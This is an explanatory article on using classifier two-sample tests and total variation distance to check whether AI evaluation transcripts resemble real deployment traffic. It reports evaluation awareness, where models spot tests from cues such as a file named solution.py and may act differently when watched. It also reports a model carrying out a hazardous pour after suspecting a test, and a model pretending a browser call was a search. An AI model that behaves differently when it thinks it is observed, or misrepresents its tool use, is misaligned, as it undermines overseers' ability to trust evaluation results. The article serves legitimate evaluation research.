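# Classifier two-sample tests for checking whether AI evaluation transcripts match deployment traffic

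## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

A classifier two-sample test is a statistical method for checking whether two collections of data come from the same source. The tester trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on labelled examples from both collections. The classifier then sorts examples it has not seen. If it does better than random guessing by more than chance would explain, the collections differ. The method is common in neuroscience, and machine-learning researchers have used it to judge whether computer-generated samples resemble real ones. In AI safety, it can help show whether the tests developers run on a model resemble the model's real use.

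An evaluator usually has a few hundred evaluation transcripts and a body of deployment traffic. Each evaluation transcript records one interaction staged to test a model, including prompts, replies and tool results. Deployment traffic consists of a model's interactions with real users and real systems. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts. If the model misbehaves in 2% of the staged interactions, the evaluator wants to know whether it will misbehave in about 2% of the real ones, which depends on how closely the two kinds of transcript match.

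### Why a mismatch matters

Evaluation prompts may be unrepresentative of deployment traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that evaluators often choose prompts because they are likely to elicit failures. If half the prompts in a suite ask for dangerous instructions but only one in ten thousand real prompts does, the failure rate will be far higher in the suite than in deployment, even if the model treats each request identically in both settings.

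A separate problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. An evaluator might copy an ordinary coding request word for word but still reveal the test by asking for the answer in a file called solution.py, one of the cues that Williams and colleagues found in the reasoning of a model asked to spot evaluations. The model may then behave differently than it would in deployment, even though the request is representative. Li and colleagues note that it may behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

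*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different things. A model can recognise a test without showing any outward sign. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of each of six models.

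It is less settled whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers shifted a model's safety-relevant behaviour by manipulating its internal sense of being in a test, though the size and direction of the effects varied between models. It also cites work in which adding or deleting the model's written remarks about a test had at most small effects on its answers. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it voiced suspicion of a test in its reasoning and in 39% of the others. Yet in one episode the model suspected a test, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to carry out a hazardous pour, and poured. Suspicion also may not explain the difference between the two rates, since the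 episodes that arouse it may differ in other ways. Evaluators therefore have no good grounds for assuming either that recognition distorts a result or that it does not.

### The statistical vocabulary

To illustrate the terms with one crude feature, suppose that the user's first message names a file in 60% of evaluation transcripts and 20% of deployment transcripts.

A *distribution* is the list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. For this feature, the deployment distribution is 20% "file" and 80% "no file". Whole transcripts also have a distribution, but the list is far too long to write down. A *sample* is a finite number of draws from a distribution. A sample of 300 deployment transcripts should contain about 60 that name a file, though it could easily contain 50 or 70 by chance.

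A *two-sample test* takes one sample from each of two distributions and checks whether the samples differ by more than chance would produce. If a feature appears 55 times in one sample of 300 and 65 times in another, both samples could easily come from a single distribution, but counts of 60 and 180 would then be very unlikely. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the test can reject, in this case that evaluation transcripts and deployment traffic share one distribution.

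The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a classifier labels 100 unseen transcripts, each equally likely to come from evaluation or deployment, and gets 60 right. If the two kinds share a distribution, each label has a 50% chance of being correct, and the probability of getting 60 or more right is about 0.028, which is the p-value. The evaluator fixes a threshold in advance, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. With 100 transcripts and a threshold of 0.05, rejection requires at least 59 correct labels.

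The test can produce two kinds of error. A *type-I error* is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. For example, an evaluator compares two halves of the same deployment log, the classifier gets 61 out of 100 right by chance, and the evaluator reports a difference that does not exist. The threshold caps the probability of this error at 5%. A *type-II error* is missing a real difference. For example, a classifier with a long-run accuracy of 60% gets only 56 out of 100 right, so the evaluator does not reject the null hypothesis. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated difference is present. A classifier with a long-run accuracy of 60% reaches the threshold of 59 correct out of 100 about 62% of the time, so the test has about 62% power against that difference and misses it about 38% of the time.

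Evaluators hope for a match, so we call a test *failed* if the classifier beats chance by enough to reject equality, and *passed* otherwise. Passing does not prove equality, as the 38% already suggests.

### From transcripts to a single number

Classical two-sample tests were built for single measurements, such as height or temperature. A transcript can run to thousands of words, and the older tests quickly lose power in data with that many dimensions because any finite sample is spread too thinly. In *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing* (2003), Jerome Friedman proposed using a classifier to reduce each observation to a single score. His method pools the two samples, labels each observation by its origin, and trains the classifier to score how likely an observation is to come from the first sample. An ordinary one-dimensional test can then compare the two sets of scores.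 *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) applied the idea with modern neural networks and used a simpler statistic, the share of held-out examples (those kept back from training) that the classifier labels correctly. If the distributions are equal, no classifier can label more than half of the held-out examples correctly in the long run.

Friedman warned that null hypotheses are "seldom strictly true", and that given enough data a good learning machine will detect any difference, however small. The warning is especially relevant here because staged transcripts and real ones will almost never have exactly the same distribution. The evaluator therefore learns little from a rejection alone, and needs a measure of distance to determine how large the difference is.

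### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance*, or TV, between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. In the file example, "names a file" has probability 60% under one distribution and 20% under the other, and "names no file" has 40% and 80%. Both differences are 0.4, so TV is 0.4. Equivalently, TV is the fraction of one distribution's probability that would have to move to turn it into the other (Michel and Näf, 2020, *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*).

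TV is exactly related to classification accuracy. Balakrishnan (2019) explains the link with a guessing game in the lecture notes *Intermediate Statistics*. Someone tosses a fair coin, draws an evaluation transcript on heads and a deployment transcript on tails, and shows the player only the transcript. The player guesses which way the coin fell. In the file example, the best strategy is to guess "evaluation" when the message names a file and "deployment" otherwise. This strategy is right for 60% of evaluation transcripts and 80% of deployment transcripts, so its average accuracy is 70%, or 1/2 + 0.4/2, where 0.4 is the TV.

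The general case takes two lines. Write P for the evaluation distribution and Q for the deployment distribution, and let A be the set of transcripts that some classifier calls "evaluation". With balanced classes its accuracy a is

a = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A)).

By definition, P(A) − Q(A) is at most TV, so a is at most 1/2 + TV/2. The *optimal classifier*, the one with the highest possible accuracy on the two distributions, reaches this bound by putting into A exactly the transcripts that are more probable under P than under Q.

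### What a classifier proves about the distance

Turning the inequality round gives the first of two facts on which the rest of the subject depends:

TV ≥ 2a − 1.

Any classifier, however crude, gives a lower bound on TV. If its true accuracy is 70%, TV is at least 0.4. In general, TV ≥ 2ε, where ε is the *edge over chance*, the true accuracy minus one half. Michel and Näf state the bound in a form that does not need balanced classes: TV is at least the share of evaluation transcripts that the classifier identifies correctly, plus the share of deployment transcripts that it identifies correctly, minus one.

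True accuracy means accuracy over an unlimited supply of fresh transcripts. An evaluator has only an estimate of it, so the bound must be lowered to allow for chance. Michel and Näf give a formula for this. For a classifier that correctly labels 70 out of 100 transcripts of each kind, the formula lowers the bound from 0.40 to about 0.29 at 95% confidence.

The same arithmetic applies to published figures. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label whole transcripts as evaluations or real traffic. It labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each of six groups of conventional evaluations. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives a TV distance of at least roughly 0.93 between each group and deployment traffic, close to the maximum of 1. The inequality holds for any rule that assigns labels, so it doesn't matter that the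 detector wasn't trained on labelled examples.

### What the distance implies about behaviour

The second fact explains why an evaluator should care about TV. The probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most TV. For any fixed behaviour that a grader can identify from a transcript, such as lying about a tool result, the transcripts that show it form an event. The behaviour's rates in evaluation and deployment therefore differ by at most TV.

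The same holds if the evaluator compares only prefixes, where a *prefix* is the part of a conversation before the reply under study. Let b(x) be the probability that the model misbehaves after prefix x. The difference between the two misbehavior rates is the sum of b(x)(P(x) − Q(x)) over all prefixes. This sum is largest when b is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 everywhere else, and then it equals TV.

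"Fixed" means that the function b must be the same in evaluation and deployment. This requires the same model with the same settings, and prefixes that include everything the model saw, including system instructions and tool results. The bound then covers evaluation awareness as well as unrepresentative inputs, because a model can recognise a test only from what is in the prefix. If cues that reveal a test occur in 3% of evaluation prefixes and never in deployment, the model can behave differently on that 3%, but TV is already at least 0.03.

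In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved a closely related result for classifiers trained on one kind of data and applied to another. Their bound on the new error rate is the original error rate plus a divergence equal to twice TV and a term for any change in the correct labels, which corresponds to b changing between settings.

The bound can be informative for common behaviours. With a misbehaviour rate of 2% in evaluation and a TV of 0.05, the deployment rate is at most 7%. The bound is very loose for rare behaviours. Williams and colleagues measured 35.2 cases per 100,000 deployment turns in which GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A TV of only 0.01 would allow the evaluation and deployment rates to differ by 1,000 per 100,000. The actual difference can also be much smaller than the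 bound. If every evaluation transcript had a date stamp that no deployment transcript shares, TV would be 1, but the misbehaviour rates could still be identical.

### A floor where the evaluator needs a ceiling

To apply an evaluation result to deployment, the evaluator needs to know that the total variation distance (TV) between the evaluation and deployment transcript distributions is small. A classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV. High accuracy shows that the distributions are far apart, but accuracy near 50% is consistent with any TV, because the classifier may be poor. For example, a program that answers at random scores 50% even when TV is 1.

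A test with a competent classifier can also miss a real difference because of the cut-off used to turn the classifier's scores into labels. Michel and Näf built two distributions that were identical except that 1% of the draws from the second came from a displaced cluster. They trained a random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees, on 10,000 draws from each. With the usual rule of choosing whichever label the forest scored above one half, its accuracy was 49.9% and the p-value was 0.65, so the test did not detect the difference. When they raised the cut-off to 0.7 and left the forest unchanged, the p-value fell to 0.0009.

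The same limit applies to the most encouraging result in the OpenAI study. Williams and colleagues also simulated deployment transcripts by having a model regenerate the next reply after real conversation prefixes. Their detector labeled 5.12% of these transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. By the inequality, these rates imply that TV is at least 0.003, but they set no upper bound. To get one, the evaluator would have to know that the detector was close to optimal, and Ben-David and colleagues note that the distance itself cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

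## Choosing the two samples to compare

Total variation distance depends on which two distributions are compared, and the evaluator chooses both when collecting the samples. The same evaluation can be close to one office's coding sessions and far from ChatGPT conversations worldwide.

### The opening prompt, the prefix or the whole transcript

The evaluator must decide how much of each interaction to show the classifier. The opening prompt alone is easy to collect and contains no model-written text, but it omits cues that appear later. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a language model continue real coding sessions towards staged temptations. Partway through, one of the tested models, Kimi K3, wrote that an invented identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". A comparison of opening prompts would have missed that cue.

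The prefix is usually the best unit to compare, because the bound on misbehaviour rates depends only on the distance between prefixes. Whole transcripts also include the reply, so comparing them mixes differences in what the model received with differences in what it did.

To see how, let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of prefix x in evaluation and deployment, and let e(y|x) and d(y|x) be the probabilities of reply y to that prefix in each setting. TV equals half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so for whole transcripts

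TV = ½ Σ |P(x) e(y|x) − Q(x) d(y|x)|,

where the sum runs over all prefixes and replies. If the same model with the same settings produced both samples, e and d are identical and the sum reduces to the distance between the prefixes. Including the replies then changes nothing. But suppose the prefixes match perfectly and the models differ. TV is then the average distance between the two models' replies to the same prefix. If the tested model opens 70% of its replies with a heading and the deployed model opens 30% that way, TV is at least 0.4, even though the evaluation's inputs are flawless.

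The two samples often come from different models, because evaluators often test a model before release, when only its predecessors have any traffic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compared staged sessions from each model tested with real sessions that all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using prefixes reduces the effect of this mismatch but does not remove it, since after the first turn a prefix contains a model's earlier replies.

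How prefixes are drawn can also affect the comparison. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns at random rather than conversations, so a conversation with twenty user turns was twenty times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. If an evaluator drew one prefix from each staged conversation and compared them with a sample like theirs, the prefixes in the two samples could differ in length purely because of the sampling.

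### Where the real transcripts come from

A developer's own logs are the closest available record of deployment, but they cover only part of it. For their main experiments, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5-series reasoning models, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026, and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. They left out:

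- Temporary Chats and employee traffic
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- the API, through which other companies' software calls the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models
- conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process

The ChatGPT sample omits account identifiers and identifiable personal information. An evaluator can use it to test whether transcripts match ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but not whether they match traffic from business customers or coding agents.

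Outside evaluators seldom have such logs, and some use sessions from people in their own circle. Souly and colleagues used sessions from their own institute with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used 50 Claude Code sessions from fellows of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Such sessions are recent and include tool calls, but they come from small groups of people working on AI safety. The fellows donated their sessions for internal use only, so outsiders cannot repeat that comparison.

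The alternative is public data. Researchers collected the best-known set, described in *WildChat* (2024), by offering free chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the release of their conversations. They automatically removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and links. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that they have since labelled toxic prompts and removed some users who asked to be removed. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that because the chatbots required no account, they may have attracted people from countries that ban ChatGPT, or people keen to try prohibited content.

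WildChat is also old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. About 67% of their sample had two user turns or fewer, and 3% were a single greeting. The set contains little agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The paper's forecasts of real misbehaviour were much worse for behaviours tied to such work. A later WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of apparently non-conversational activity late in that period and uses only data from before September 2024.

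For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users had shared through public links between April 2023 and October 2025. The dataset preserves citations, reasoning traces and code artifacts. But people choose what to share, and presumably share few dull or private conversations. Coverage of the platforms is also uneven. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 94,086 ChatGPT conversations and only 911 from Claude in a version downloaded in August 2026.

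For coding agents, *SWE-chat* (2026) provides almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers opted in to a logging tool. *AgentLogs* (2026) argues that collecting sessions this way favours successful ones. Its own dataset has 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, but nearly all come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

An evaluator who has two sets of real user conversations, such as WildChat and ShareChat, can check how much the choice between them matters by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the two sets are as easy to tell apart as the evaluation is from either one, a failed test against one of them is weak evidence of a problem specific to the evaluation.

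### All traffic or only matched tasks

Safety evaluations often stage situations that are rare in deployment, so a classifier can usually distinguish their transcripts from deployment traffic as a whole by topic alone. Souly and colleagues separate differences in the task, such as a request to retrain a model so that it reports wrongdoing less often, from differences in the environment, such as how the simulated user writes and what the tools return. To isolate the environment, they had a language model summarise each real Claude Code session as a task, then ran those tasks through their evaluation software.

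They then showed models a real session and a staged one and asked which was the evaluation. On the matched tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. On the sabotage scenarios that the institute wanted to run, every model tended to identify the staged session, often because the stakes were high. The matched comparison is therefore evidence that the software is realistic, but not that the sabotage evaluation as a whole is.

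The two kinds of difference are related by an inequality:

TV between the samples ≤ TV between their task mixes + average TV within a task,

where the average weights each task by its frequency in the evaluation. A matched comparison addresses only the last term. That can be enough if the evaluator knows the task mix in deployment and reweights the results. In the earlier example, half the prompts in a suite are dangerous requests, against one in ten thousand real prompts. If the model fails on 20% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of the rest in both settings, its failure rate is about 10% in the suite and about 0.1% in deployment.

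Matching the samples by task can also expose flaws that differences between tasks would hide. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first user message from each of their 50 real sessions and had an auditor, a model that plays the user and the tools, re-create the rest. A prompted judge, which is a language model not trained on labelled examples, then picked the more realistic of two transcripts. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the tested model, re-creations made with two realism techniques won 27% and 29% of comparisons when the real session could come from any of the 50 tasks (50% would be parity). Both win rates were below 20% when the re-creations were compared with the original session for the same task.

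Lim and Neo's results also support pairing. They made 90 staged continuations from ten real sessions and had a judge compare each with 30 other real sessions. The continuations won 42% of these comparisons, and the sessions they came from won 43%. Differences between the ten source sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the continuations' win rates. Without pairing, an evaluator would mostly have measured which sessions happened to be in the sample.

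### Building a matched sample from real traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to obtain matched inputs without imitating users. The developer draws user turns at random from recent conversations with a deployed model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that turn and has the candidate model write the next reply. Graders then label the replies for misbehaviour.

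A classifier given only these prefixes should be unable to distinguish them from the traffic they came from. The transcripts can still differ from the candidate model's own deployment traffic, because users may bring different requests to the new model and the software that generates the replies may differ from the live product's.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own traffic and compared the misbehaviour rates with those of the original replies. The prefixes and the model were the same, so any systematic gap had to come from the software or the tools. To isolate the effect of older prefixes, they then compared the regenerated rates with GPT-5.4's rates on prefixes from GPT-5.2 traffic.

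The largest forecast errors came mainly from the software and tools. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. In practice, the team predicted that GPT-5.4 would make 1.7 sham browser searches per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. A close match between prefixes is therefore not enough if the tools behave differently once the model starts to reply.

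The age of the prefixes also matters. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although system prompt updates complicate that comparison. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing prefixes from the most recent traffic.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls and an unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems. For about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, the team used another model to simulate the tool results. This simulator had access to the original session, the codebase as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. When the simulator had all of these aids, a prompted judge could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

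Deployment simulation does not replace staged tests of rare situations, because OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so it cannot show how users and a new model would influence each other over several turns.

### Which model wrote the real transcripts

Even with matched tasks, transcripts differ depending on which model wrote them. Li and colleagues found that this effect was substantial using EvalDetectBench, their September 2026 benchmark of how well models recognise evaluations.

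The benchmark has 746 transcripts. The evaluation side has 98 agentic transcripts and 315 chats, drawn from 29 existing tests, and the deployment side has 145 agentic transcripts and 188 chats. The largest deployment source, with 115 transcripts, is DataClaw, a tool people use to publish their own coding-agent histories.

The mixture has some weaknesses. Agentic transcripts make up 24% of the evaluation side and 44% of the deployment side, so a classifier can beat chance just by labeling agentic transcripts "deployment" and the rest "evaluation". This difference alone corresponds to a TV of about 0.2. Some of the deployment side is also not real use. It includes 20 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke a model, and items from RealToxicityPrompts, a test set that also supplies ten of the evaluation transcripts.

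Instead of training a classifier, Li and colleagues gave each judge model a transcript followed by up to five questions, which they had selected for that judge from a list of 20. One question is whether the exchange arose from a genuine need. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation. They summarised the scores with the AUC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random deployment transcript. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

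Across 12 judges, the AUC ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). An AUC of A implies a TV of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), because the share of evaluation transcripts scoring above any cut-off can exceed the share of deployment transcripts doing so by at most TV. The TV is therefore at least 0.31 for an AUC of 0.76 and at least 0.53 for an AUC of 0.89, before allowing for chance.

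To test whether authorship matters, the team collected deployment transcripts from six models and had each model rate how evaluation-like all of them were, with about 50 transcripts for each of the 36 pairings. Authorship explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, even though every transcript came from deployment. The choice of judge explained 27%, the interaction between the two 3%, and other variation the remaining 58%. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least evaluation-like, and these scored 0.155 lower than the other models' transcripts on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who compared staged GPT sessions with real Claude sessions could therefore find a difference even if the staging were perfect.

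The effect could come from the models' style or from the tasks their users bring. To separate these, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the first user message and scored it once with the original model's reply and once with a reply from the judge. Replacing the original reply lowered the share of variance due to authorship from 2.8% to 1.0%. Opus 4.5's conversations looked the most like deployment with its own replies but the most like an evaluation with the judge's, so its replies had reversed the effect of its users' tasks.

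The effect remained when the judges rewrote the last one, three, five or nine messages of each conversation. Authorship still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance, with no steady decline. This matters for deployment simulation because the prefixes still contain an older model's replies. The trace of the older model is harmless if both samples use prefixes from the same traffic, but a classifier can use it to distinguish simulated transcripts from the new model's own traffic after release. The experiment was cruder than OpenAI's, however, because the judges could not call tools when they rewrote agentic sessions.

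Li and colleagues recommend taking deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family. Where these are unavailable, they propose a correction. They group the deployment transcripts by the author's family and by type, chat or agentic. A score s in a group with mean m and standard deviation σ then becomes

0.9 s + 0.1 (M + S(s − m)/σ),

where M and S are the mean and standard deviation for the judge's own family. The small weight of 0.1 limits the influence of groups too small to give reliable averages. The correction raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought it closer to the value from same-family transcripts.

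The evidence for that weight is weak. The team chose it partly because the correction raised the rank correlation with the same-family ranking of judges from 0.83 to 0.89, which is the smallest improvement possible with six judges. An evaluator training a classifier is safer using one model family for both samples from the start.

### Giveaways to remove or record

A nuisance difference separates the samples without affecting the behaviour under study. Many arise from the way someone collected or stored the transcripts. Before training, the evaluator should check at least these:

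- Length: count the turns and words in each sample, and draw similar proportions of short and long transcripts. Some of Ahlqvist and colleagues' staged transcripts were three to five times longer than their baseline, which may be why the judges found them unrealistic.
- Truncation: cut both kinds of transcript at the same sort of place, such as just before the second user message. Li and colleagues cut a few deployment transcripts to a fixed window around an incident, and an abrupt start or end could give these away.
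- Dates: take both samples from the same months where possible, because model names, software versions and news events reveal the period.
- Templates: look for sentences that recur across staged prompts, and for a single project that dominates the real ones. Lim and Neo found that a random draw of 100 sessions would have taken about 30 from one codebase, so they balanced the draw across codebases.
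- Privacy filters: if a filter has replaced names with placeholders in the real transcripts, run it on the staged ones too.
- System prompts: record whether each log includes the developer's instructions to the model. Their absence from a log does not show that the model received none.
- Tool formats: convert tool calls and results to one notation, without changing their content.
- Misbehaviour: if the unit is the whole transcript, include real sessions in which a model misbehaved. Lim and Neo put ten among their 30 reference sessions so that misbehaviour alone would not mark a transcript as staged.

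Cleaning can also hide differences that the test should find. Applying the same processing to both samples can reduce the TV between them but never increase it. Any difference that remains after cleaning therefore existed in the original transcripts, but a passed test applies only to the cleaned ones. For example, if the evaluator deletes file names such as solution.py from both samples, the classifier may find no difference, but the tested model still sees those names and can use them to recognise the evaluation.

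The evaluator should remove from the transcripts only what the model never saw, such as log metadata or placeholders that a privacy filter added later. If the model saw a cue that distinguishes the evaluation from deployment, the evaluator should change the evaluation and collect new transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this for coding agents by running the tested models inside the real software, including Claude Code and Codex, so that the system prompts and tool definitions matched deployment. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of comparisons in which the judge mistook the staged transcript for the real one from 9% to 21%. If a visible cue can't be removed from the evaluation, the evaluator can run the test with and without it and report both results, but only the result that includes the cue is relevant to how the model will behave.

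## Training the classifier and computing the p-value

Once the evaluator has two comparable samples, the test takes little code. Most mistakes come from letting information about the held-out transcripts leak into training or from treating related transcripts as independent.

### The basic procedure

Lopez-Paz and Oquab set out the test in five steps. For transcripts they are:

1. Pool equal numbers of evaluation and deployment transcripts, and label each by its origin.
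2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that a transcript comes from the evaluation.
4. Score the test set. Call a transcript "evaluation" if its score is above one half, and record the share of correct calls.
5. Work out how often guessing would do at least as well. This is the p-value.

If the two distributions are equal, each call in step 5 has a 50% chance of being right. The number of correct calls out of n follows a Binomial(n, 1/2) distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. For large n, the accuracy is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 test transcripts and 1.1 points for 2,000.

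This argument fails if the test set influences the classifier, so the evaluator must fix the vocabulary, feature scaling and classifier settings using the training set alone. The evaluator can compare any number of classifiers within the training set, for example by cross-validation, which trains on part of the set and scores the rest in rotation. Comparing them on the test set raises the chance of a false rejection. If the evaluator runs three independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and reports the best, that chance is about 14%. Dividing the threshold by three corrects for this.

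Training on more of the transcripts gives a better classifier but leaves fewer for testing, which makes the estimate of its accuracy noisier. The usual choice is an even split.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on research papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference. They trained a small neural network to separate papers on two topics, such as Bayesian inference and neuroscience, and used test sets of 138 to 394 papers. The test's power was 1.00 in all five pairings at a significance threshold of 0.01. When both samples consisted of papers on Bayesian inference, the test rejected equality in only 0.2% of 500 trials, so the high power was not due to a test that rejects too easily.

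These differences were coarse, however. Words such as "infer" and "Markov" are enough to identify a paper on Bayesian inference, whereas a staged coding session may differ from a real one on the same task only in a file name or in how the user complains. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a few hundred transcripts will be enough to detect subtle differences.

### What each kind of classifier can detect

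The option that takes the least compute is to turn each transcript into a list of word counts and fit a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. It is good at detecting distinctive vocabulary, such as template phrases or the invented company names that recur in staged scenarios, and it can read a transcript of any length. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) points out that word-count classifiers avoid the 512-token limit of standard transformer models (a token is a word or part of one) and are easier to explain. The evaluator can read off the words with the largest weights. But word counts discard order, so a session in which the tests pass and the user then complains looks the same as one in which the complaint comes first.

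Counts of grammatical and stylistic features can help the classifier when a language model plays the user. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a logistic regression on linguistic features separated human from model-written text with an AUC above 0.9 in every type of writing tested. The evaluator should still train on the two samples rather than reuse an existing detector of AI text. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared three sets of German texts and found that properties that indicate AI writing in one set can indicate human writing in another.

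A second option is to train a simple classifier on embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *ChEmbed* (2025) used this method to compare passages from the chemistry literature with encyclopedia passages. Among passages of matched length, a classifier that used embeddings scored 93.6%, while one that used only word and character counts scored 47.1%, about chance. Embeddings can capture genre and paraphrase, but one odd file name may barely change the embedding of a long session.

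The classifier on top of the embeddings also matters, because a linear layer adds up weighted features, while decision trees can use combinations of them. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, built two samples of 300 observations with five measurements each. Every measurement had the same distribution in both samples, but in one sample the last two were correlated at 0.8. A random forest detected the difference with a p-value of 0.0099, whereas a logistic regression on the same measurements would have had almost no signal for telling the samples apart.

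The third option is to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing its training on the labelled transcripts. The model can use word order and context, and may detect that a tool result contradicts an earlier one. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared the options on 22 datasets. Large language models beat traditional word-count methods by about 7% on average and small language models by about 2%, but took about 590 times as long as the traditional methods. The advantage varied greatly, as the macro-F1 scores for four of the datasets show. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight, with a maximum of 100.

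| Dataset | Task | Word counts with logistic regression | RoBERTa (small) | Llama 3.1 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOS-5736 | topic | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| 20NG | topic | 89.4 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| SST2 | sentiment | 79.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| TREC | topic | 68.7 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

Word counts did about as well as the large model on the first two datasets and far worse on the others. The benchmark is only a limited guide to transcripts, because its smallest dataset has 5,000 documents, many more than most evaluators have, and Cunha and colleagues capped the language models' input at 256 tokens, a small fraction of a long coding session.

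The choice of features can also hide a difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that classifiers trained on raw pixels could tell computer-generated photographs from real ones almost perfectly, however good the generated ones looked, because the generator left a faint checkerboard pattern. They switched to features from a network trained on natural photographs so that the comparison would depend on the images' content. An evaluator who used content-based features for transcripts could miss a formatting quirk that the tested model can detect.

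The evaluator can leave the choice of classifier to software. In *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022), Kübler, Stimper and colleagues used a program that tries many kinds of classifier on the training set and combines the best within a time limit. They still encourage users who suspect a particular difference to design the test around it. For example, an evaluator who suspects that simulated tool results differ from real ones could train a classifier on the tool results alone.

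### Accuracy and its alternatives

Accuracy is easy to interpret and leads directly to a bound on TV, but it treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, argue that accuracy wastes power partly because it takes so few values. With 40 test examples, it can move only in steps of 2.5 percentage points, so a small change in the data usually doesn't affect it, and a threshold rarely gives exactly the false rejection rate the evaluator wants. Rejecting at 26 or more correct calls out of 40 gives a rate of about 4%, and rejecting at 25 or more gives nearly 8%, so an evaluator who wants at most 5% has to use the threshold of 26.

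Rosenblatt and colleagues compared accuracy tests with tests that directly check whether average measurements differ between two groups. On brain scans of people listening to voices and other sounds, the direct test found 1,232 regions that responded differently, and the accuracy test found 441. The direct tests also usually had more power in simulations with 40 observations, though most of the simulated differences were shifts in averages, which direct tests are designed to find. With so few observations, accuracy changes in coarse steps, which can keep the test's false positive rate below the intended 5%. This explains only part of the difference in power, because a random tie-breaking rule that restored the full 5% rate helped only slightly. The researchers also attribute the difference to the data lost to held-out sets and to classifier settings that suit prediction better than testing.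 With 2,000 test transcripts the steps are tiny, but accuracy still ignores how confident the classifier is in each prediction.

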